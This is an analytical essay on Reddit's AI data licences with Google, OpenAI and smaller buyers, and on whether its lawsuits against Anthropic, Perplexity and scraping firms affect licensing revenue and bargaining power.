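Google and OpenAI signed licences for Reddit's data in early 2024, more than a year before Reddit's first AI lawsuit. Smaller buyers such as Cision and Sprinklr, whose software tracks what people say about brands, also signed before that lawsuit. Reddit has since sued Anthropic, Perplexity, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. None of the five is known to have settled or bought a licence, and the one known attempt at mediation, with Anthropic, failed.

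Microsoft negotiated with Reddit in 2024 without reaching an agreement, and Reddit has not announced a licence with Microsoft or a lawsuit against it. Being shut out of Reddit was evidently not enough to make Microsoft accept the price on offer that year.

The lawsuits have not produced any publicly named licensees. Other revenue rose from $35 million in the quarter in which Reddit sued Anthropic to $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, but this doesn't show that the lawsuits brought in licensees, because most of the increase came at least six months after the suit and Reddit hasn't said who paid it. There is no evidence that any company quietly bought a small licence because it feared being sued, though a confidential contract would leave none.

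The lawsuits may do more to keep existing customers than to win new ones. Google and OpenAI have less reason to pay if their competitors can take the same posts for free. When an analyst asked about the lawsuits in October 2025, Huffman said Reddit's job was to protect its data "for our business, for our users and for our paying partners". Neither Google nor OpenAI has said that the lawsuits affect what it is willing to pay, so any effect on keeping customers is an inference.

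The lawsuit could also weaken Reddit's position as a seller. Until a court rules, an AI company has to allow for the chance that scraping Reddit is illegal, and a licence removes that risk. If the California courts decide that copyright law overrides Reddit's contract claims, the risk becomes smaller and a licence becomes less valuable, though Reddit could still sell convenience, new posts and deletion notices. A win for Reddit would make a licence more valuable, particularly if it came with an order covering Anthropic's models.

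Reddit has other bargaining power that has little to do with the courts. It had more than 27 billion posts and comments by the third quarter of 2026, having added about a billion in the second quarter alone, so an old copy of the archive soon goes out of date. Reddit can also afford to lose a licence worth 2% of its revenue because it has an advertising business. Google's power comes mostly from the visitors it sends to Reddit, and that power is declining, though losing all those visitors at once would hurt Reddit badly.

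A higher price from Google in 2027 would therefore be hard to attribute to the lawsuits, since fresh posts and falling search traffic could explain it equally well. A settlement that included a licence with Anthropic or Perplexity would be much clearer evidence of their effect, especially if Reddit disclosed the price. A one-off payment would show only that a defendant wanted to end a lawsuit.
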